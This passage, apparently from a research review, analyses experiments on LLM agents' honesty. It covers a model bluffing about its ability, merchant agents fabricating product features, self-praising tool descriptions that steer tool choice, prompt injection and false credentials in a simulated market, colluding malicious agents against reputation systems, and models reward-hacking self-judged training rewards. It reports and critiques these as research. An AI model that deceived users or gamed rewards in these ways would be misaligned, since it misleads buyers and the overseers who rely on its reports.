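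For nine combinations of beliefs, the user trusts the agent so little that no report affects its fees in equilibrium. The model still bluffed on 38% to 53% of hard tasks in these cases, depending on δ, so fees don't fully explain its behaviour. The strategic role itself may have encouraged it to bluff.

The bluffing rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. It ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions, so no single rate describes how this model behaves. The lowest rate, which is the headline result, came from a version that made the model estimate its payoffs before reporting. The highest came from a version that didn't say how the user made decisions.

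### The same incentive on real questions

A second experiment used multiple-choice mathematics questions and did not tell the model its chance of success. The model answered each question twice, once in response to a plain request for an answer and a confidence level, and once as the agent in the first round of the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| Measure | Plain question | Question in the game |
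|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers, in percentage points | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Correct answers when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but inflated reports explain only about a third of the increase. The rest came from a drop in accuracy, which remained when the game prompt was shorter or allowed a longer response. The paper does not identify the cause of the drop.

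The reports also became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the game, 56% of the reports gave a confidence of exactly 100%, so a user who delegated only at very high confidence would have had little protection from incorrect answers.

When the model had given a confidence below 60% when asked plainly, it reported at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because questions chosen for an unusually low report tend to get a higher one the next time. Zhou and colleagues saw large changes in confidence even when they simply asked models to report again.

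### Estimating the loss to the user

*The Confidence Game* estimates that the model's reports would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation (the extra value a user would get from an honest agent compared with no agent).

A simplified calculation with even odds for both traits gives a similar figure. Half of all tasks are easy, and delegating an easy one gains the user 0.25, so an honest agent gains her an average of 0.125 per round. If half the agents are strategic and bluff on 56% of hard tasks, she wrongly delegates 14% of all tasks and loses 0.45 each time. On average she loses 0.063 per round, about half the gain.

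The paper assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round. In the simplified calculation, this assumption raises the loss in that round to 90% of the gain and the average over both rounds to 70%. In the paper's own estimate, about two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, which the experiment did not measure.

The 68% estimate also relies on the assumptions that the user takes every report at face value and that the true proportions of honest and able agents match her beliefs. It treats less able agents as bluffing as often as able ones, but in the 20 cases where the model played a less able agent, it bluffed 11 percentage points less often. On the other hand, the estimate uses the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and the version with the costliest reports gave a loss of 85%.

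A user who knew how often strategic agents bluff could recover only 29% of the loss. The rest is unavoidable because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. If every agent were strategic and fewer than 64% were able, a trusting user would do worse than with no agent.

### Merchants that invent product features

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) act as merchants in markets built from real brand catalogues. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's recorded features, then wrote a listing. A claim counted as fabricated if the full catalogue record did not support it, even if the product had the feature.

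Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of added claims were not supported by the record, even though merchants were instructed to list only genuine features. The paper defines this share as the fabrication rate, but its abstract describes the result as fabrication in a majority of listings.

The prompts conflicted with the honesty instruction. In one, the merchant's "ONLY objective" was to be more attractive than its competitors. Another included a warning that omitting a rival's feature would lose the sale, and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." The results are good evidence that an honesty instruction can fail when another instruction opposes it, but weaker evidence about merchants that receive no such opposing instructions.

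Yang and colleagues also tried six wordings of the honesty instruction. Fabrication rates ranged from 43% to 93% under the first kind of pressure and from 52% to 83% under the second. The most effective wording warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. It lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini under the first kind of pressure, but Gemma and Llama still fabricated 81% and 72% of the time.

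False claims also attracted language-model buyers. Given an honest listing and a copy with invented features added, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini chose the false one at least 95% of the time. They could not check the claims, and the prompt told them to choose the best value from the listed features and price.

### A penalty based on complaints

In Yang and colleagues' market, the platform cannot check products and sees only complaints. Some misled buyers complain, and so do some satisfied buyers who are mistaken. The complaint rate is

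D = p_det H + p_false(1 − H) + noise,

where H is the harm from fabrication, p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains and p_false is the chance that a satisfied buyer does. Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1. In every round, it recovers by ρ(1 − r) and falls by a penalty P. A lower reputation means fewer sales.

The simplest choice is a flat penalty, P = cD. An honest merchant has H = 0 but still receives complaints at the rate p_false. Its reputation stops changing when recovery equals the penalty, at

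r = 1 − c p_false/ρ.

If c = 3, p_false = 5% and ρ = 0.5, an honest merchant cannot keep a reputation above 0.70 for long. Raising c to deter dishonest merchants would lower this limit.

The proposed penalty, called CARP, is instead

P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ).

With the tolerance band τ, a merchant loses reputation only when its complaint rate exceeds the level expected from mistakes. In the experiments τ was about 7.5%, so an honest merchant with a complaint rate of 5% would lose none.

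The factor 1 + λr increases the penalty for merchants with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely and therefore complain less when misled. With λ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation faces about 4.6 times the penalty that a merchant with a reputation of zero faces for the same excess complaints.

This only partly offsets the missing complaints, because the formula subtracts τ before applying the factor. Suppose two merchants cause the same harm, H = 1, and misled buyers complain 92% of the time about the untrusted one but only 20% of the time about the trusted one. The penalty is 0.845c for the untrusted merchant and 0.575c, about a third less, for the trusted one.

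In Yang and colleagues' simulations, honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under each of three established methods of tracking reputation, 91% under a flat penalty with c = 3, and 89% under CARP without its tolerance band. CARP had the best overall score for all four models, counting both misled buyers and sales that honest merchants lost. It worked partly by reducing the sales of merchants that continued to lie.

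### What changed the merchants' behaviour

The merchants under every policy in that comparison had an extra feature called SPARC. When a merchant's reputation fell, SPARC added a note to its prompt saying that a change in its last listing was hurting it and that it should reverse the change. One version kept a reminder in the prompt for all later rounds.

To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the note, Yang and colleagues compared four conditions:

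| Condition | Penalty | Note in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Placebo about organising and presenting the listing |
| C | Yes | The same placebo |
| D | Yes | SPARC note |

The placebo appeared in the same rounds as the SPARC note and was about as long. On its own, it changed fabrication by at most four percentage points, and adding the penalty made almost no further difference. With the SPARC note and its lasting reminder, fabrication was 57 and 62 points lower than in condition B for the two models that fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two.

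Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants became honest to protect their sales. The four conditions cannot establish this, because none of them gave merchants the SPARC note without a penalty. Merchants may instead have followed an instruction to reverse their last change. When the note appeared in every round, merchants became more honest even where they lost nothing by lying.

Explaining the incentive worked less well than the SPARC note. Repeatedly stating in the prompt that unsupported claims would reduce reputation and sales left fabrication near 50%, while the note lowered it to between 6% and 31%. A platform would have trouble using this result because independent sellers write their own agents' prompts.

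### What the platform must assume

The platform can use CARP without knowing which claims are true, but it also has to choose several numbers without that knowledge. It can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, provided that nearly honest merchants are the largest group. This condition may not hold in the markets that most need a penalty. If nearly every merchant fabricates, even the lowest complaint rates will include justified complaints, and the platform will set τ too high.

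The platform cannot estimate λ from complaints, because it never learns how many buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues derived their value of λ from an assumed relationship between reputation and complaints, and suggest estimating it from audits in future. The platform must also choose the base severity c and a safety margin for τ.

A merchant could try to fabricate just enough to stay within the tolerance band. Models advised to do this, but not told the exact value of τ, were bad at it. They fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims and misled 24% to 35% of buyers despite the penalty. A merchant that calculated the amount perfectly would avoid the penalty and cause harm of only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm would rise to 0.088 if misled buyers complained only 30% of the time, and to 0.125 if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The penalty fails when complaints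 about dishonest merchants are hardly more frequent than mistaken complaints about honest ones.

### Claims backed by a deposit

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a market where buyers can discover a product's real quality after buying it. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Each seller chose a product's real quality, high or low, and the quality it advertised. Prices depended on the advertised quality, so a seller that advertised high quality but delivered low saved the difference in production costs, C(high) − C(low), on every such sale.

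In one version of the market, buyers had only ratings to guide them, and these appeared after a delay. In another, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit E that the seller would forfeit if a buyer challenged the claim and proved it false. If buyers challenge with probability p, lying about a product with a warrant pays only when

C(high) − C(low) > pE,

ignoring any effect on later sales. A buyer has a reason to challenge a false claim only if the deposit is larger than the cost of the challenge. A seller can avoid the risk by offering no warrant, but buyers may take its absence as a bad sign.

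Lei and colleagues found that sellers misrepresented quality when only ratings constrained them, and did so less when warrants were available. An earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers had the same result. A warrant, like the deposit in the section on agents that can misreport, works only with reliable checks. Yang and colleagues assume the platform has no such checks.

### Tools that praise themselves

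Experiments on how models choose software tools are closer to ordinary use because they need no strategic role or simulated payoff. A model that can call outside tools usually receives only each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The tool's developer writes the description, so any praise in it is a self-report.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that worked identically. They added a sentence to only one tool's description. They presented each of 258 requests twice, swapping the order of the tools. The table shows how often two of the models used each tool correctly. The figures can add up to more than 100% because a model could call both tools.

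| Claim added to one description | GPT-4.1: edited tool, original tool | Qwen2.5-7B: edited tool, original tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective function for the purpose | 79.5%, 18.0% | 58.1%, 18.2% |
| Should be called whenever possible | 71.5%, 23.6% | 49.8%, 25.4% |
| Both of the above | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
| Actively maintained | 79.7%, 18.6% | 47.7%, 27.1% |
| Developed by Google | 66.7%, 46.5% | 37.4%, 37.6% |
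| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 57.9%, 45.0% | 38.2%, 37.8% |
| Recommended by Bill Gates | 58.1%, 50.8% | 37.2%, 39.0% |

Adding a claim that the tool was the most effective function and an instruction to call it whenever possible gave the edited tool more than seven times as much correct use as the original. The claim also increased correct use without the instruction. Mentioning famous names or user numbers had smaller effects on GPT-4.1 and almost none on Qwen.

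A larger test with ten models and 658 requests gave similar results. The models correctly used tools with assertive descriptions in 81.8% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the originals. For descriptions that mentioned well-known names, the figures were 55.1% and 39.4%, and for those with numerical claims, they were 51.8% and 43.6%.

The tools were identical, so choosing the one whose description praised it did not make the answer worse. The experiment therefore does not show that a model would choose such a tool over a better one. Small cues can also have large effects when nothing else distinguishes two options. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so position had almost as large an effect as the strongest claims.

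*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) also found that presentation had large effects. On graph problems, the model Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of cases, depending on which of three descriptions it saw. Moving the description to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, changed the highest call rate across prompt wordings by 24 to 51 percentage points for each of three models. A developer could therefore gain by testing many harmless-looking descriptions, even without making a false claim.

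### False credentials in a simulated market

A market with different sellers allows a harder test, because a buyer can compare a seller's claims with what the seller offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulation of such a market, developed at Microsoft. Language models act for customers and for businesses such as restaurants. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The simulation has two versions, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

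Each customer wants particular items and amenities at a low price. The customer's utility is the value of the purchase minus its price, and that value is zero unless the whole request is met. Awards and endorsements aren't part of the formula, so if one changes what a customer buys, the customer is responding only to the seller's claimed standing.

The experiments include six manipulation tactics, ranging from psychological persuasion to prompt injection, which hides instructions to the buyer's model in a message. One tactic uses false credentials, such as "Michelin Guide featured" (InfoQ, 2025). The experiments compare the tactics across models and in markets with more or less competition, which tests whether credible alternatives protect a buyer from a false claim.

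The market's results without manipulation suggest why a false credential could matter. When the search gave customers' agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Customers did worse with an ordinary text search, and longer lists of results made them worse off still. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted every business it found, but most models contacted only a few. If a credential helps a business become one of those few, a better business with a plainer description may never be contacted.

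## Experiments that weigh stated confidence against track records

A buyer meeting a new seller has little information except the seller's claims, but agents that work together repeatedly can also judge one another by past performance. Much of the research on such judgments uses multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer the same question, may revise their answers after reading the others', and then settle on one answer. The simplest method is to take a majority vote. Other systems give more weight to agents that state high confidence or have a good record.

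### Counting votes

Suppose three agents judge whether a software patch works. It does, but agent C is confident that it doesn't:

| Agent | Answer | Stated confidence | Odds from confidence | Past accuracy | Odds from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | 75% | 3 | 80% | 4 |
| B | Works | 80% | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| C | Fails | 95% | 19 | 50% | 1 |

A majority vote gives the right answer by two to one. A weighted vote can convert each percentage p to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply the odds of agents that give the same answer. No rule does better if the percentages are the agents' true chances of being right, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

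Weighted by stated confidence, "works" scores 3 × 4 = 12 and "fails" scores 19, so C's answer wins. Weighting by past accuracy leaves "works" at 12 but lowers "fails" to 1, so C's answer loses. Weighting by past accuracy can also let a correct minority win. If B had sided with C, they would have formed a wrong majority, but A's odds of 4 would still have beaten their combined odds of 3.

Multiplying odds gives overconfident agents a lot of influence. One agent that claims 99% outvotes three that agree with one another and claim 80% each, by 99 to 64. Adding percentages is safer, because no agent can outvote two that agree on a different answer and each claim more than 50%. But it makes less use of real differences in ability. For example, if past accuracies were added, B and C together would beat A by 1.25 to 0.8.

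### Confidence rises during discussion

Agents that debate also influence one another's confidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three, five or seven agents, using seven open-weight models from Llama-3.2-3B to gpt-oss-120b. The eight datasets covered finance, medicine, ethics, programming, general knowledge and multi-step reasoning.

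In most tasks other than programming, each agent first answered alone and gave a confidence score. It then saw the other agents' answers, scores and explanations, and could revise its own. This continued until the agents agreed or had completed five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

Between the first and final rounds, average confidence rose by 10.49 points to 89.34% in runs that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.54 points to 93.10% in runs that ended with a correct one. If these figures all cover the same runs, the averages were about 79% and 88% before the agents saw one another's answers, and discussion reduced the gap from almost nine points to less than four.

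Confidence started lower in wrong runs and had more room to grow, so its larger rise there is weaker evidence than it seems. It rose by about 50% of the remaining distance to 100% in wrong runs, compared with 45% in correct runs. The shrinking gap in confidence between correct and wrong runs matters more for a weighted vote, and suggests that a system should record confidence before discussion begins, when the scores are more informative. The procedure did not reward agents for sounding sure, so the result is evidence of miscalibration rather than strategic misreporting.

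Groups that agreed in the first round were also right more often (82%) than groups that needed more rounds (46%), probably in part because they had easier questions. In groups of three, a correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.9% of runs, and the group overruled a correct minority in 11.4%. In groups of seven, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. Larger groups are more likely to contain at least one agent with the right answer, which may explain some of the increase in overruled minorities but can't explain why correct minorities prevailed less often.

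Pitre and colleagues advise against using stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate. A record of verified accuracy could help a group recognise a correct minority. Three methods published in 2026 learn from history which agents to trust, but once in use they rely on a model's evaluation of earlier work, agreement among agents, or both, rather than on known correct answers.

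### Marking a peer's old answers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) show a model its peers' answers to five earlier questions, without saying which were right. The model then answers a new question with help from the same peers.

Putting all of this in one prompt works poorly. Zhou and colleagues trained small models on histories in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong, then reversed the peers' reliability for the test question only. Models that relied on the record should have followed the peer that was now wrong. But when the peers explained their answers, the reversal changed accuracy by at most about five percentage points, because the models were judging the current explanations and mostly ignoring the record.

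Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) therefore separates the two tasks:

1. The model sees only the earlier questions and answers. It assesses its peers and, in one version, names the most trustworthy.
2. It then sees this assessment, the new question and the peers' current answers, and gives its own answer.

In ECL, the model writes a new assessment each time from the history it receives, rather than applying a numerical update rule. ECL uses correct answers only in training. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, received separate rewards for naming the peer that the experiment had made reliable and for answering the new question correctly. The larger models had no such training.

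In use, each model has to grade its peers' past answers itself, so ECL works best on questions the model can already answer and worst on those where a weak model most needs a better-informed peer. The trained Qwen3-4B found the reliable peer 99% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, but only 50% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time.

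In the adversarial tests, one of four peers always gave and explained the correct answer. The other three argued for wrong answers by adding small errors to their reasoning. The table gives accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions, using the version of ECL that names a peer. In the last column, the peer with the good record gives a wrong answer to the new question.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | ECL | ECL, trusted peer turns wrong |
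|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

Zhou and colleagues compared ECL with a model that read its peers' answers without any history. They did not compare it with a vote, which could at best have produced a tie because three of the four peers were always wrong. When the peers were four different models that all tried to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, but the test had only 40 questions, so this is a difference of three answers.

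The last column shows the downside of relying on a record. For Gemini 3 Flash, history adds 11 points when the trusted peer stays reliable and subtracts 22 when that peer turns wrong, assuming the model does equally well without history in both cases. Using the history then helps on average only if the trusted peer turns wrong less than a third of the time.

### Reputation from agreement

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same danger with a geometry problem. Three malicious agents with good reputations submit the same wrong answer, while seven honest agents give the right one. A vote weighted only by reputation picks the wrong answer if the malicious agents' average weight is more than 7/3 times that of the honest agents.

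MiniRep therefore also scores the quality of each current answer, based on how much the other agents agree with it and the probability of being correct that a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) assigns it. Before the vote, MiniRep adjusts each agent's reputation for the quality of its current answer and any signs of manipulation. It limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model and selects seven of the ten agents. For mathematics problems, it then adds up the selected agents' weights for each answer.

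After the vote, MiniRep uses the same scores to update each agent's long-term and recent averages. Suspicious behaviour lowers the agent's influence on later tasks. None of these scores uses the correct answer, so an agent that dissents correctly may lose reputation if most of the models make the same mistake and the small model also fails to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks with three malicious agents out of ten. In three of the attacks, the malicious agents coordinated on a wrong answer, sometimes supporting it with different arguments. In two, they behaved well until they had built a reputation. In the other two, they made a small change to a good answer, such as replacing one arithmetic operation. The experiments covered 100 tasks and 112 combinations of attack, models and choice of malicious agents for each dataset.

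| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 59.25% (majority) | 66.75% | 54.37% (Beta) | 61.95% |
| Programming, tests passed | 79.50% (majority) | 77.75% | 77.92% (EigenTrust) | 78.15% |
| Emotion labels, all correct | 21.50% (Beta) | 21.75% | 19.59% (Beta) | 21.16% |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.42% (majority) | 34.42% | 34.87% (Beta) | 33.94% |

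Beta is an older reputation system that counts good and bad results. Without attacks, MiniRep beat an unweighted majority vote by 7.5 points in mathematics but did worse in programming and on partial credit for emotion labels. Under attack, the majority vote did no better than Beta in mathematics, so MiniRep beat the majority vote by at least 7.58 points.

The mathematics results do not clearly show that reputation helps. Without attacks, none of the established reputation systems beat the unweighted majority. These systems received the same kind of estimated quality scores after each task as MiniRep, but only MiniRep also assessed answers before the vote. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from that check. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems, so they cannot separate the effect of the check from that of reputation. They also ran no rounds of discussion, so they did not test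 reputations among agents that persuade one another.

### Watchdogs without a central judge

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, adapt a reputation system from computer networks in which devices join, leave and pass on messages without central control. Each agent sends its messages to others whose declared roles suit the content, avoiding those it distrusts. One agent gives the final answer, without a vote.

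An agent keeps two counts for each peer, x for faulty messages and y for acceptable ones. Both start at 1. After each new message, it updates them:

x ← λx + s, y ← λy + (1 − s),

where s is 1 if the message is faulty and 0 otherwise. The factor λ, which is at most 1, gradually reduces the weight of older evidence. The estimated fault rate is x/(x + y).

The value of s comes from a "watchdog", a language model that judges whether the message is useful and consistent with the context. In the experiments, the watchdogs ran on the same model as the agents, so they could have missed errors they would have made themselves.

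Agents can also ask one another for their counts. Unless an agent trusts the witness, it ignores a report that differs too much from its own belief, allowing for the uncertainty in both. It adds accepted reports at a reduced weight. This makes it harder for a liar to ruin a peer's reputation, but it can also exclude an honest witness that was the first to notice a change. The printed measure of trust rises when a witness fails the test, so its direction is probably reversed. Neither the watchdogs nor the witnesses have access to verified outcomes.

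Li and colleagues tested groups of five agents on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, and prompted some of them to give misleading reasoning. With three adversaries and two honest agents, accuracy was 83.0% with reputations and 33.3% without. With one adversary, the figures were 87.6% and 83.7%. Watchdogs can succeed against a hostile majority because they judge each message separately instead of counting how many agents support it. A single honest model working alone scored 81.7%, only slightly less than the reputation system scored with three adversaries.

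The baseline closest to an unweighted vote is self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. It scored 82.4%, while the full system scored 88.2% with no adversaries. The system scored 86.9% without reputation, so reputation contributed little to that difference.

### Rewarding the group

A designer can train agents to express uncertainty more usefully instead of correcting for unreliable confidence. *Don't Lie to Your Friends* (2025) proposes collaborative self-play, which rewards a group of agents when they reach a correct answer together. Unlike a seller paid for being chosen, an agent in such a group gains nothing by persuading the others of a wrong answer.

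Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of being right, agent B has a 30% chance, and the group follows whichever sounds more confident. If B reports that it is unsure, the group follows A, and both agents' expected reward is 0.8. If B claims to be certain and the group follows it, their expected reward is 0.3. Training on the joint reward therefore encourages B to let A answer.

The reward in this example only requires the statements to put the agents in the right order, not to give accurate probabilities. The group would choose A whether A said 60% and B 20%, or A said 99% and B 90%. An outside learner could therefore misread the statements as calibrated probabilities. The method also needs correct answers during training, and it needs a reward that all the agents share, which competing sellers on a platform do not have.

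### Limits of track records

A new agent has no track record, so the system has to assume how reliable it is. In the watchdog method, a newcomer starts with an estimated fault rate of 50%. An agent with a worse rate can therefore improve its standing by registering again under a new name. Starting newcomers with less trust would remove that advantage, but it could also leave a good newcomer without work. In a debate, every agent answers every question, so a newcomer can build a record before anyone relies on it. The drawback is that all the agents have to run each time.

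An agent's record on one task may also be a poor guide to its performance on another. Zhang and colleagues had to rank their models separately for each dataset because the order changed from one to another. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of 80 documentation tasks and 40% of 20 debugging tasks. Its overall success rate is 80%, higher than that of an agent that succeeds on 70% of both, but the second agent is the better choice for debugging. Separate records for each type of task would show this, though each would contain fewer results. With 20 debugging results per agent, the chance of ranking the two wrongly could still be as high as 17% under the Hoeffding bound from the first section.

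Even within one kind of task, agents can build good records by doing easy work. Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds on 95% and 60%. If each does 100 tasks, and 90 of A's are easy while 90 of B's are hard, their overall success rates are 88.5% for A and 63.5% for B. A learner that compares these rates will give the next hard task to A, although B is twice as likely to succeed. Comparing agents on the same questions, or only on tasks of similar difficulty, would avoid this problem.

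An agent can also earn trust in order to exploit it. In the watchdog method with λ = 0.9, an agent with a long faultless record can send seven faulty messages in a row before its estimated fault rate exceeds 50%, even if the watchdog catches every one. If older evidence never lost weight, an agent with 100 faultless messages could send about 100 faulty ones before passing that threshold. Discounting old evidence faster reduces this risk, but it also lets a dishonest agent restore its reputation sooner.

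An agent may build a reputation before it attacks, and MiniRep's check of the current answer is meant to catch it as soon as the attack starts. Zhang and colleagues report eight programming tests of such attacks. MiniRep beat the best other method in five, tied in two and lost in one. It won by one to three tasks out of 100, too few to establish that it handles these attacks better.

Records that count all tasks equally are especially easy to exploit when some tasks are worth much more than others. An agent that earns trust on 50 tasks worth 1 unit each may gain more by cheating on a task worth 200 units than it could earn from its reputation. A platform could reduce this risk by requiring a deposit or an independent check before assigning a task worth more than the agent would lose by cheating.

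## Training on self-judged results compared with checked results

An agent's report can also change the agent if training uses the report as a reward. Training with verifiable rewards usually compares a language model's answer with a reference answer or runs its code against tests. Someone has to supply those answers or tests, so researchers have tried rewards that a model can generate alone from self-reports, such as its confidence in a response or the most common of its answers.

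Much of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a similar method. The model writes several responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, often divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Researchers can therefore replace a checked reward with a self-judged one without changing the rest of the procedure.

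### Confidence as a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a measure of confidence called self-certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives a probability p to every token in its vocabulary V. The self-certainty of a response o is

−(1 / (|o| × |V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| × pᵢ(j)),

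where i runs over the positions in the response and j over the vocabulary. The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They tested it on other MATH problems, on the easier GSM8K and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. In one comparison, they rewarded the model for answers that matched the majority of its own answers.

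| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Self-certainty, after 10 updates | 81.1% | 61.8% | – |
| Self-certainty, full training | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| Checked answers, after 10 updates | 75.8% | 59.6% | – |
| Checked answers, full training | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority answer, full training | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |

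Training on self-certainty improved scores faster at first, but its mathematics scores were no higher at the end than after ten updates. Training on checked answers started more slowly and overtook it. The final gap on MATH500 could be due to chance, since the test has only 500 problems. Training on self-certainty did better on programming, which neither method used in training.

Some of the early improvement probably comes from learning how to respond rather than how to do mathematics. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it answered chat-format questions with repetitive nonsense. Training on confidence also cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. It failed to raise the near-zero accuracy of a Llama model that had never learned the chat format.

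The results also depended on how Zhao and colleagues measured confidence. When they rewarded low entropy, another sign of concentrated probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating a single character whatever the question. Rewarding the total log probability of a response made responses shorter, because every extra token lowers the total, while rewarding the average per token made them longer. Even self-certainty failed on a 7-billion-parameter model until they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses. With those changes, training on self-certainty matched training on checked answers, at 75.0% on MATH500.

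In another test, an unchanged copy of the original model scored confidence throughout training. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to each answer. Its responses suddenly became longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model scored its own responses, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents exploitation.

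Later evidence suggests that it may only delay the failure. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), self-certainty training collapsed after about 200 steps even in the most favourable case, a mathematics-specialised model training on MATH. Zhao and colleagues' main runs may have been too short to show a collapse, since at 128 problems per update, one pass through their training set takes about 59 updates and two passes about 117.

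### Agreement as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, reward agreement between a model's answers. The model answers each question n times, and each response y earns

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the n answers, and 0 otherwise.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. The training problems came from MATH, from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and from DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. The measure was average accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

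For every training set, training on agreement reached a peak accuracy roughly double the original model's. On MATH and AIME, it matched the best results from checked answers. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with checked answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level with checked answers, and then fell sharply, while training on checked answers continued to improve. Accuracy also collapsed after more than two passes through MATH.

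Agreement jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on agreement also settled on consistent but wrong final answers. However, most of their intermediate reasoning stayed intact, and their scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed. Models trained on certainty or low entropy concentrated their probability on a small set of tokens, which affected other tasks more.

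Neither agreement nor self-certainty was a reliable reward across models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that agreement remained stable over long training only for the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions, training on agreement raised the reward sharply before performance worsened, and training on self-certainty collapsed completely.

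### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a model answers a question 32 times, and each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is 15, which appears 10 times, but 12 appears 14 times and the other 8 responses vary. The average reward is 14/32, or 0.44. Training makes 12 more likely. If every response eventually gives 12, the average reward reaches 1 and accuracy on this question falls from 31% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that maximising this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

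Average accuracy can still improve at first. Suppose a model's most common answer is correct for 60 of 100 questions. It answers correctly 70% of the time on those 60 and 20% of the time on the other 40, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%, because the gain on the 60 questions outweighs the loss on the other 40. Accuracy cannot rise above 60% unless training on some questions improves the model's answers to others.

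Overall accuracy collapses only if the model goes further than settling on its most common answer to each question. It can also earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, and Shafayat and colleagues argue that it does this more readily when the real problems are hard. Once all 32 responses agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer changes the model. With a checked reward, a constant answer would be rewarded only on the few questions where it was correct.

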